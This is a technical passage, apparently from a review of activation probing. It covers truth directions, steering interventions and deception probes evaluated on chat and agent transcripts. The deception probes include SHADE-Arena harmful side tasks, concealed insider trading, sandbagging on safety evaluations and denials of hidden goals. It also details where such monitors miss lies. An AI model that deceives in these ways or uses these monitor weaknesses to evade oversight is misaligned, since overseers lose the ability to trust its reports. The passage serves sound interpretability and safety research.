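The result also differs from those for grammar, where probes on random networks often do well. When Voita and Titov randomised every layer of ELMo above the word vectors, part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. A word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech, but a classifier with no information about salmon can't tell from the words "salmon" and "bird" whether a salmon is a bird.

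*Probing the Geometry of Truth* concludes that simple probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves and that the direction comes from pretraining. The experiment shows that these probes can't reach an AUROC of 1.0 by learning the task from about 115 statements and random activations, but it doesn't show what pretraining contributed. Trained weights may provide a truth direction, but they may also provide the animal's recalled class and its stated class, which the probe could compare, or a measure of how expected the text is. In each case, the probes would fail on random weights and succeed on trained ones.

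Random weights also make it harder to identify the words in a statement, so the probes on GPT-2 may have failed because they couldn't tell which animal the statement was about. A more demanding baseline would preserve the words but lack the facts. Azaria and Mitchell's test with BERT, where the same probe network reached only 54% accuracy, comes closer to this, although BERT is a different model and has some factual knowledge.

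Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression on medical answers with randomly shuffled labels, keeping the facts in the test set out of training. Its AUROC averaged 0.488 over all the layers they probed. They take this as confirmation that their main probe responds to correctness and not to spurious structure in the activations.

This conclusion is too strong. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the data, including text probability and answer length, so even a probe that relied entirely on length with the real labels would fall to chance with shuffled ones. A probe with unlimited capacity would also get about 0.5, because the test facts are new, so the result doesn't show how much the probe can memorise.

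The control does test the experimental procedure. If test labels had leaked into training, the shuffled version might have scored well above chance. The control doesn't fully account for the choice of layer, because 0.488 is an average over layers while the main results come from the best one. With 200 test answers, the standard error is about 0.04, and the best of a dozen layers could reach 0.55 or more by luck. Choosing the best layer can't explain the main probe's 0.775 on textbook prose, but it could matter for scores closer to chance. Selecting the best layer for the shuffled probe too would make its score comparable to the main probe's.

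Another comparison in the same study is better evidence that the language models themselves distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Because the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether an answer is medically correct, Mishra and colleagues could also score each answer by the model's probability of replying "Yes" rather than "No". This score had the same average AUROC as the probe for Llama-3-8B and was within 0.01 of it for Qwen2.5-7B. The outputs of these two models therefore separate correct from incorrect answers about as well as the probe does, although similar AUROCs don't show that the score and the probe agree on individual answers. For the smaller Gemma models, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.04 and 0.05. The difference may come from information that these models represent but don't use in their replies, or from correlates such as answer length.

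## Does the model use the direction that the probe finds?

A probe can predict a property perfectly from activations even if the language model doesn't use that information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with an added neuron that is −1 if a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it never changes the model's output, but a probe can read the subject's gender from it without error. A neuron that stored whether a statement is true could also have no effect on the output.

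A less extreme case is more likely in practice. A layer might represent truth because this helps predict whether a correction follows, while the model's answer to "Is this statement true?" depends on something else. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

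Testing the second condition requires an intervention. Adding a small vector $\theta$ to an activation changes the model's output by roughly $g\cdot\theta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Probe training uses activations and labels but not $g$, so the probe's direction can separate the classes perfectly even if adding it to the activation has little effect on the output.

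### Making a false statement count as true

Marks and Tegmark ran this test on LLaMA-2. Their prompt contains two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third for the model to label. While the model processes the third, they add a probe's direction to the activations if the statement is false and subtract it if the statement is true. They do this at the statement's last word and full stop, in the layers that their patching experiment identified. The directions come from other datasets, such as cities, so the test also measures transfer.

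They scale each direction so that adding it gives the average false training statement the same probe score as the average true one. They then record the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over the true statements ($PD^+$) and over the false ones ($PD^-$). With an asterisk for the value after the intervention, the normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}, \qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}$$

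Suppose the average difference is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.2, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
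|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
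| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction had the largest effect for every training set, often by a wide margin. In the 70B model, its lead was smaller, and the logistic regression direction had a slightly larger effect in two of the eight comparisons that used truth labels. All three methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, so their accuracy did not reflect these differences.

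A probe can become more accurate while its direction has less effect on the model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the mean-difference direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

### Why equally accurate probes can have different effects

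Part of the difference comes from the scaling. Let $\delta$ be the mean-difference vector. For a probe with weights $w$, the scaled vector is

$$\theta = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This is the projection of $\delta$ onto $w$. It equals $\delta$ for the mean-difference probe and is shorter for any probe with a different direction.

In the earlier example with correlated noise, $\delta$ was (2, 0), and logistic regression's more accurate direction was proportional to (1, −0.8). Its scaled vector is (1.22, −0.98). Suppose the rest of the language model responds to a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The table gives each vector's effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements.

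| The model responds to | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 61% |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 100% | 12% |
| $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ | 100% | 100% |

A model that doesn't correct for the noise as logistic regression does responds less to logistic regression's vector, although that probe is more accurate.

The 100% figures for the mean difference are weaker evidence than they appear. Adding $\delta$ moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one, so any linear response to the activation changes by the full gap between its true and false averages, whichever feature the model uses. A large effect on the training statements would therefore be little evidence that the model uses truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark's result is stronger evidence because the vector from city statements also worked on Spanish translations, so the two datasets share at least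 one feature that affects the answer.

That feature could be something other than truth. The last two rows of Marks and Tegmark's results come from text that is neither true nor false and ends in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. The mean difference between these two kinds of text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 for cities. This may be because truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish translations. The correlation is −0.89 on negated translations, so repeating the intervention there would help separate the two.

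### Steering answers on TruthfulQA

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used truth directions to change what a model writes. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA. Attention heads are the parallel units within a layer's attention step, and each one adds its output to the residual stream. The best probe reached 83.3% validation accuracy, while many others were no better than chance.

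They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $a_h$ of each one at every token the model generated:

$$a_h \leftarrow a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers.

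The table compares directions, each at its best intervention strength. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Direction | Strength $\alpha$ | Truthful × informative (%) | Change on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
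| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The mean difference did best here too, and differences in vector length can't explain this because Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction. They conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. However, the mean difference disturbed the model's other predictions more than four times as much as the probe weights did. Its score apparently had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points over five runs, compared with 1 for the probe weights, so the size of its 7.5-point lead is uncertain.

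The vectors also helped somewhat beyond TruthfulQA. Without further tuning, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. But simpler methods can do better. In a comparison that used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, putting solved examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, while the intervention scored 43.5%.

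Both this experiment and Marks and Tegmark's are early results from LLaMA models released in 2023. The gap between directions was narrower in LLaMA-2-70B, so the mean difference may not have the same advantage in current models.

### Removing directions one after another

Adding a direction shows whether it can change the output. Removing directions shows how much information about a property remains without them. In iterative nullspace projection, one trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation and trains a new probe on what is left:

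$$x \leftarrow x - (\hat{w}\cdot x)\,\hat{w}, \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied this to deception. They had six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer to an MMLU question. They then used logistic regression on the final token's activation to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Two of the models were DeepSeek versions with extra training in reasoning, and the probe's accuracy was above 90% on the larger one.

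It took about 20 rounds of removal to bring the probes down to chance for Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Boxo and colleagues interpret these counts as the number of linear directions that encode deception. They acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

The number of rounds also depends on the probe. In the example with correlated noise, the class means differ only along the first axis. Removing the logistic regression direction (1, −0.8) leaves part of this difference, so a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the mean-difference direction (2, 0) leaves only the uninformative second coordinate, so AUROC drops to 0.5 after one round.

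If the two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average log loss on those data than a constant output. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing every score in a class with the class's average score never increases the average loss. With equal average activations, this replacement gives both classes the same score. Removing a single direction, the difference between the class averages, is therefore enough to prevent logistic regression from achieving a lower log loss than a constant output on the data used to compute that direction.

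Logistic regression can take many rounds because its direction may be far from the mean difference. If the two are 80 degrees apart, one round shortens the mean difference by only 1.5%. A count near 100 could therefore reflect many separate features, one feature that the procedure removes in small steps, or a mixture. Li and colleagues found that a second probe at right angles to the first still beat chance on TruthfulQA, and concluded that truth occupies a subspace instead of a single direction, but the second probe could also have been detecting what remained of a single feature.

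The term "the truth direction" is therefore misleading unless we say what the direction is supposed to do. It could mean the direction that classifies familiar statements best, the mean difference, the general direction $t_G$ that transfers across topics, or the direction with the greatest effect on the answer, and these can be four different vectors. Boxo and colleagues' experiment concerns only the first, because they measured the accuracy of new probes after each removal and not what the models wrote.

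### Why curved probes are harder to test

A linear probe has the same gradient, $w$, at every activation, so there is one vector to add. The gradient of an RBF SVM depends on where one starts:

$$\nabla s(x) = 2\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i\,K(x_i, x)\,(x_i - x)$$

Moving an activation along the gradient of the SVM's score takes it towards nearby true training statements and away from nearby false ones. For the four points that no line separates, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and weights of 1, the gradient is (0.23, −0.23) at the false statement (−1, 1) and (−0.23, 0.23) at the false statement (1, −1). These gradients are opposites, so their average is zero, and a vector that raises one statement's score would lower the other's.

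Following the gradient step by step doesn't solve the problem. From either false statement, the path leads to (0, 0), where the score and the gradient are both 0. This is the center of the four training points, and the language model never produces that activation for a statement.

A multilayer probe can be even more misleading. For example, the network with the score $|u + v| - 1$ has the gradient (1, 1) at (−0.9, 1), just beside a false statement. Following this gradient until the score reaches 1 leads to (0.05, 1.95). The probe gives this point the same score as a true statement, but the nearest true statement is 1.34 away. The second coordinate stands for polarity, and its value is almost twice that of any affirmative statement. If the language model's answer changes after such a shift, the model may be reacting to an abnormal input. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out that the model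 uses the same information in normal operation.

Linear vectors can also push activations out of their normal range, especially when $\alpha$ is large. *Parasite Features* summarises work by Grant and colleagues that distinguishes harmless departures from ones that activate pathways the model doesn't otherwise use. The mean difference is somewhat protected because it moves the centre of the false statements onto the centre of the true ones, whereas a gradient has no such target.

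One way to avoid gradients is to remove the entire part of the activation that the probe uses. SAPLMA's first hidden layer computes 256 weighted sums, so the probe ignores any part of the activation at right angles to the 256 weight vectors. Researchers could remove the subspace spanned by those vectors while the language model runs and compare the damage with that from removing 256 random directions. Little extra damage would suggest that the model doesn't depend on the information the probe uses. Greater damage would show that the subspace matters, but not that the model combines its features in the same way as the probe.

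### Causal claims that are too easy to satisfy

Researchers can also use interventions to search directly for a non-linear representation. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, such as one that first determines whether a statement is true and then chooses an answer. To test this, researchers train an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which should hold the truth value. They replace those coordinates with the ones from another statement, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the rest of the model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

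Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every network then implements every algorithm for its task:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each output.
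- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Since each activation is unique to its input, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, sending the activation to a point that produces the required output depending on which two inputs are involved.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Non-linear maps reached nearly perfect intervention accuracy on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, even when the models' weights were random. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model got better at the task. This is the causal counterpart of the debate about strong probes and selectivity, because the map itself can perform the computation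 that researchers attribute to the model.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that the map works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. They suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses. For truth, this would mean testing a map on topics absent from its training data, as with probes.

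Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, hold that whether a model implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted maps. They argue that the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation, guided mainly by generalisation and prediction. They note that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This gives some support to starting with linear maps, but most of the research they cite looked only for linear structure.

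Linear maps can mislead as well. Suppose true and false statements differ only along a direction $d$, which the model ignores, while a second direction $s$ at right angles to it controls the answer. Let both have length 1, and let the two statements $x_T$ and $x_F$ differ by $2d$. Replacing the false statement's component along $u = (d+s)/\sqrt{2}$ with the true statement's changes its activation by

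$$\bigl((x_T - x_F)\cdot u\bigr)\,u = d + s$$

The activation has moved along $s$, although the two statements did not differ along $s$. The answer changes because the intervention has connected two directions that are separate in the model. *Parasite Features* is named after such combinations. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which $d$ has no effect on the output and $s$ is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it uses directions that don't affect the output.

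Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature in Llama-3.1-8B's addition of two-digit numbers. Their linear map seemed to locate the carried 1, and swapping it changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two-dimensional subspace the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.1%. The model can evidently add without that subspace, though the authors caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

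A mean-difference vector is less prone to this error than a map trained to change the output, because it has a component along $s$ only if true and false statements differ along $s$ on average. A test still worth running is to remove the vector from the activations while the model judges statements, and compare the accuracy with that after removing random vectors. If accuracy fell much further than it did with random vectors, the model would be relying on something along that direction. If accuracy stayed the same, the model might be ignoring the direction, or it might have the same information elsewhere in its activations.

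## When does a larger probe detect more lies in conversations and agent transcripts?

Larger probes have detected more lies in some language models and fewer in others. In the biggest comparison so far, giving the probe activations from more tokens and more of the language model's layers seems to have helped more than adding hidden layers to the probe. Neither change helps much if the lies in the training examples are a different kind from those the probe is meant to detect.

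### Many tokens and one label

The natural place to probe a single statement is at its full stop. Conversations and agent transcripts can run to thousands of tokens. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a command line. A false claim may take up only a few of these tokens, but the label usually applies to a whole response or step. The probe therefore needs a rule for combining tokens, called pooling.

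Suppose a linear probe gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w\cdot x_t + b$. The simplest rules keep the last token's score, the average score or the highest score. For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot x_t + b) = w\cdot\bar{x} + b$$

If one token in a 50-token answer scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, while the maximum is 5. But the maximum is also prone to false alarms. If each honest token had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, an honest transcript of 2,000 tokens would have an 86% chance of being flagged. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores in a sliding window and keeps the highest average.

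For answers to TruthfulQA questions, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that using the last token gave a higher AUROC than taking the average or maximum across tokens. For the sentiment of reviews, averaging was slightly but not significantly better than using the last token. A review expresses its sentiment throughout, whereas the truth of an answer may depend on its last few words.

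Labelling is also harder, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the language model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, rather than judging intent. Some of these contradict evidence in the transcript, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model says it passed. Others depend on facts about the model itself. For example, two models may deny a hidden goal in identical words when only one of them has it, and a classifier that reads only the text cannot tell which denial is the lie.

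### The logistic regression baseline

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained a logistic regression probe on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Simple factual statements appeared as the model's own responses, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each response. The training text therefore stops at, for example, "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false, so the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations.

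In tests where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. But it sometimes flagged plainly honest responses, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered it insufficient as a robust defence.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and it was only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say in neutral conditions. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A flat boundary could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly in each of those nine datasets, but training on instructions hadn't produced it.

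They then trained 2,000 linear probes to see which choices mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the difficult part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697 without any increase in the probe's capacity. This is an optimistic estimate of the gain, because they chose the best instructions for each dataset using its test results.

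### Polynomial probes

The truncated polynomial classifier that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, introduced adds products of coordinates to a linear probe. Let $z$ be the average activation over a text's tokens. With terms up to degree $n$, the score is

$$s(z) = b + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r^{[k]}\,\bigl(z\cdot u_r^{[k]}\bigr)^k$$

The vectors $u_r^{[k]}$ and coefficients $\lambda_r^{[k]}$ are learned. Each term projects the activation onto a direction and raises the result to a power, so with 4,096 coordinates and $R = 64$, the quadratic part has about 262,000 parameters. A separate weight on every square and pairwise product would require 8.4 million.

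Two quadratic terms solve the earlier example of four points that no line separates, since

$$uv = \tfrac{1}{4}(u+v)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(u-v)^2$$

Training starts with an ordinary linear probe, freezes it, and then adds higher-degree terms one degree at a time, so dropping those terms leaves the original linear probe. This saves computation because the higher terms are needed only when the linear score is uncertain. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, the linear probe alone classifies a text with a probability of 0.97, while one at 0.6 goes on to the quadratic terms.

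Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, not lies, using 86,800 training texts. In some language models, the method improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of request, and by up to 6% over a multilayer probe. These are the largest gains among many comparisons, so a typical gain is smaller.

### Attention and covariance

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh. It has a query vector $q$, which sets the weights, and a value vector $v$, which sets the scores:

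$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot x_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(q\cdot x_j)}$$

If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the ordinary average. In the 50-token answer above, suppose $q\cdot x_t$ is 6 for the token that scores 5 and 0 for the others. That token then gets 89% of the weight, and the answer scores about 4.5 instead of 0.1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a larger version, which passes each activation through a small multilayer network and then adds several such attention scores.

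An attention probe needs data to learn its weights, and the result can depend on the random starting point. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains three attention probes and averages their scores. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe was consistently worse at detecting unsafe responses than a linear probe on averaged activations. The paper suggests that examples of the rarer class contribute too little to training for the probe to learn which tokens matter.

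A probe can also measure how features vary together across the text. A polynomial probe on averaged activations misses this because it averages before squaring. If a text has two tokens with values of 1 and −1 along some direction, the square of their average is 0, but the average of their squares is 1. The difference is the variance along that direction. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that covariance pooling captures this joint variation, while mean and attention pooling don't.

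The covariance probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues use joins the activations from six layers at each token and projects them onto 64 numbers, $g_t$. It then computes

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t-\bar{g})(g_t-\bar{g})^\top$$

The probe slightly smooths $C$, takes its matrix square root $S$, and calculates 256 features $a_k^\top S\,b_k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are learned vectors. A linear classifier combines these features with 64 averages from a separate projection. The probe ignores token order, since reordering the tokens changes neither the averages nor the covariance.

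### The axial probe

The largest of the probes is a small transformer, the type of network that language models themselves use. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it axial because it attends along one axis at a time, first across tokens and then across layers:

1. It reduces the activation at every token and each of six layers to 256 numbers, and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer.
2. Within each layer, it applies an attention step across the tokens and then a feed-forward network, as a language model does.
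3. At each token, a second attention step mixes information between the layers, followed by another feed-forward network.
4. After four rounds of steps 2 and 3, it turns a summary vector at the final token into a score.

Processing tokens and layers separately reduces computation. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, each round needs about 6 million comparisons, whereas comparing every token-layer position with every other would need 36 million. The probe can, in principle, connect a feature at one token with a different feature at another token and layer, which neither a last-token probe nor a fixed average can do directly.

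### A polynomial probe on four kinds of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests whether more expressive probes transfer better between kinds of lie. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of deceptive chat responses. The probes were tested on four parts of Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by open models, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC at about 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The two-direction probe is the paper's version of Bürger and colleagues' truth-and-polarity approach.

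| The model lies about | Logistic regression | Polynomial | Two-direction | Trained within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human or an AI | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
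| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

The near-chance averages for logistic regression and the two-direction probe are misleading. On hazardous knowledge, every transferred probe ranked most lies below honest answers, and reversing logistic regression's scores would give an AUROC of about 0.87. The activations therefore contain a strong signal, but in the opposite direction to the one in the training data. Moustafa and colleagues note that similar reversals appeared in the original benchmark's results.

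About two thirds of the polynomial probe's deficit against logistic regression comes from lies about being human or an AI. The procedure may have put the polynomial probe at a disadvantage, because the probes were trained on individual tokens but tested on activations averaged over the response. Averaging the activations first doesn't change a linear probe's average score, but it does change a polynomial probe's, because the square of an average differs from the average of the squares.

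The ranking of the probes also changed with the language model. On Gemma-2-27B, the polynomial probe had an average AUROC of 0.56 on the ordinary activations, compared with 0.50 for logistic regression. Almost all of this gain came from lies about hazardous knowledge, where logistic regression scored 0.35, worse than guessing, and the polynomial probe scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and their Gemma experiment also used a broader mix of lies for training, so neither ranking is well established.

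The last column of the table comes from logistic regression, not a larger probe. Each response is followed by the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the supplied answer "No". The probe is trained on the activations over that answer for half of a dataset and predicts the labels of the other half. With the same kind of input but training data from outside the test dataset, logistic regression averaged 0.41. The rise to 0.93 therefore comes from training and testing on the same dataset, although a probe trained this way can also exploit wording that happens to accompany the lies in that dataset.

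### Four probes on 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a much larger dataset, FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. About three quarters of them add a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a lie? |
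|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | no |
| Honest | No | yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | yes |
| Deceptive | No | no |

As before, no line can separate these four points, so a linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already combined its first answer with its reply.

All four probes use the same six layers. The linear and multilayer probes read only the last token, using a separate probe for each layer and averaging the scores. The covariance and axial probes read all the tokens of the final question and reply, and combine the layers. The table gives each probe's parameter count for Qwen3.5-397B and its AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts.

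| Probe | Parameters | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24,582 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Multilayer | 6,294,534 | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| Covariance | 3,178,881 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Axial | 7,347,969 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The parameter count doesn't explain the ranking, since the covariance probe has half as many parameters as the multilayer one and does much better.

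The harder test was SHADE-Arena, in which agents work on an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also have instructions for a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They scored the answers "Yes" and "No" separately and used the difference, which cancels anything that affects both scores equally. The probe had to rank steps from the start of the side task onwards above all other steps.

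On Kimi K3, the AUROC was 0.89 for the linear probe, 0.94 for the multilayer probe and 0.98 for both the covariance and axial probes. On the other larger models, all four AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The probes differ more at the strict thresholds a monitor would need, which AUROC doesn't show. The next table gives the percentage of side-task steps that each probe caught while flagging 1% of the other steps.

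| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.6 | 16.4 |
| Multilayer | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| Covariance | 29.1 | 64.5 |
| Axial | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The ranking of the probes on Kimi K3 is the reverse of their ranking on Nemotron-3 Ultra. A developer who chose the covariance probe for its results on Kimi K3 would catch fewer harmful steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra than one who used a linear probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test steps themselves, so the false-alarm rate in real use could differ from 1%.

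The gap was again large for Kimi K3 on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The covariance and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, and the two last-token probes scored 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the follow-up question. But for false answers to politically sensitive questions, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so a larger probe could add little.

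### Non-linearity or more input?

Comparing the linear and multilayer probes isolates the effect of non-linearity, because both read the same activations. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the multilayer probe scored 0.031 higher than the linear probe for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.014 higher for Nemotron-3 Ultra. It scored 0.006 lower for Kimi K3 because Hollinsworth and colleagues had chosen the training settings on Qwen. With the best settings for Kimi K3, it scored 0.946, which was 0.023 above the linear probe.

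Switching from the multilayer probe to the covariance probe added another 0.041 on Qwen, 0.016 on Nemotron and 0.053 on Kimi K3 with its better settings. In all three models, reading more tokens and layers appears to have helped more than adding hidden layers to the probe. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3, the two steps added similar amounts, 0.05 and 0.04.

The second step changes both the input and the functions the probe computes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra input. The figures for the last-token probes are averages over six single-layer probes, and combining their scores might give better results. Those probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate in the search, so poor training may explain part of their deficit. A linear probe on the averages of the same tokens and all six layers would separate the causes better. If it matched the covariance probe, the gain would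 come from the input. An axial probe restricted to the last token would then show how much the extra layers contribute without the extra tokens.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000 DolusChat examples, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on up to 152,980 transcripts. The second team also measured how much the AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose when the training set grew from 39,000 transcripts to its full size:

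| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.003 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Multilayer | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.175 |
| Covariance | +0.007 | +0.0005 | +0.002 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.026 |

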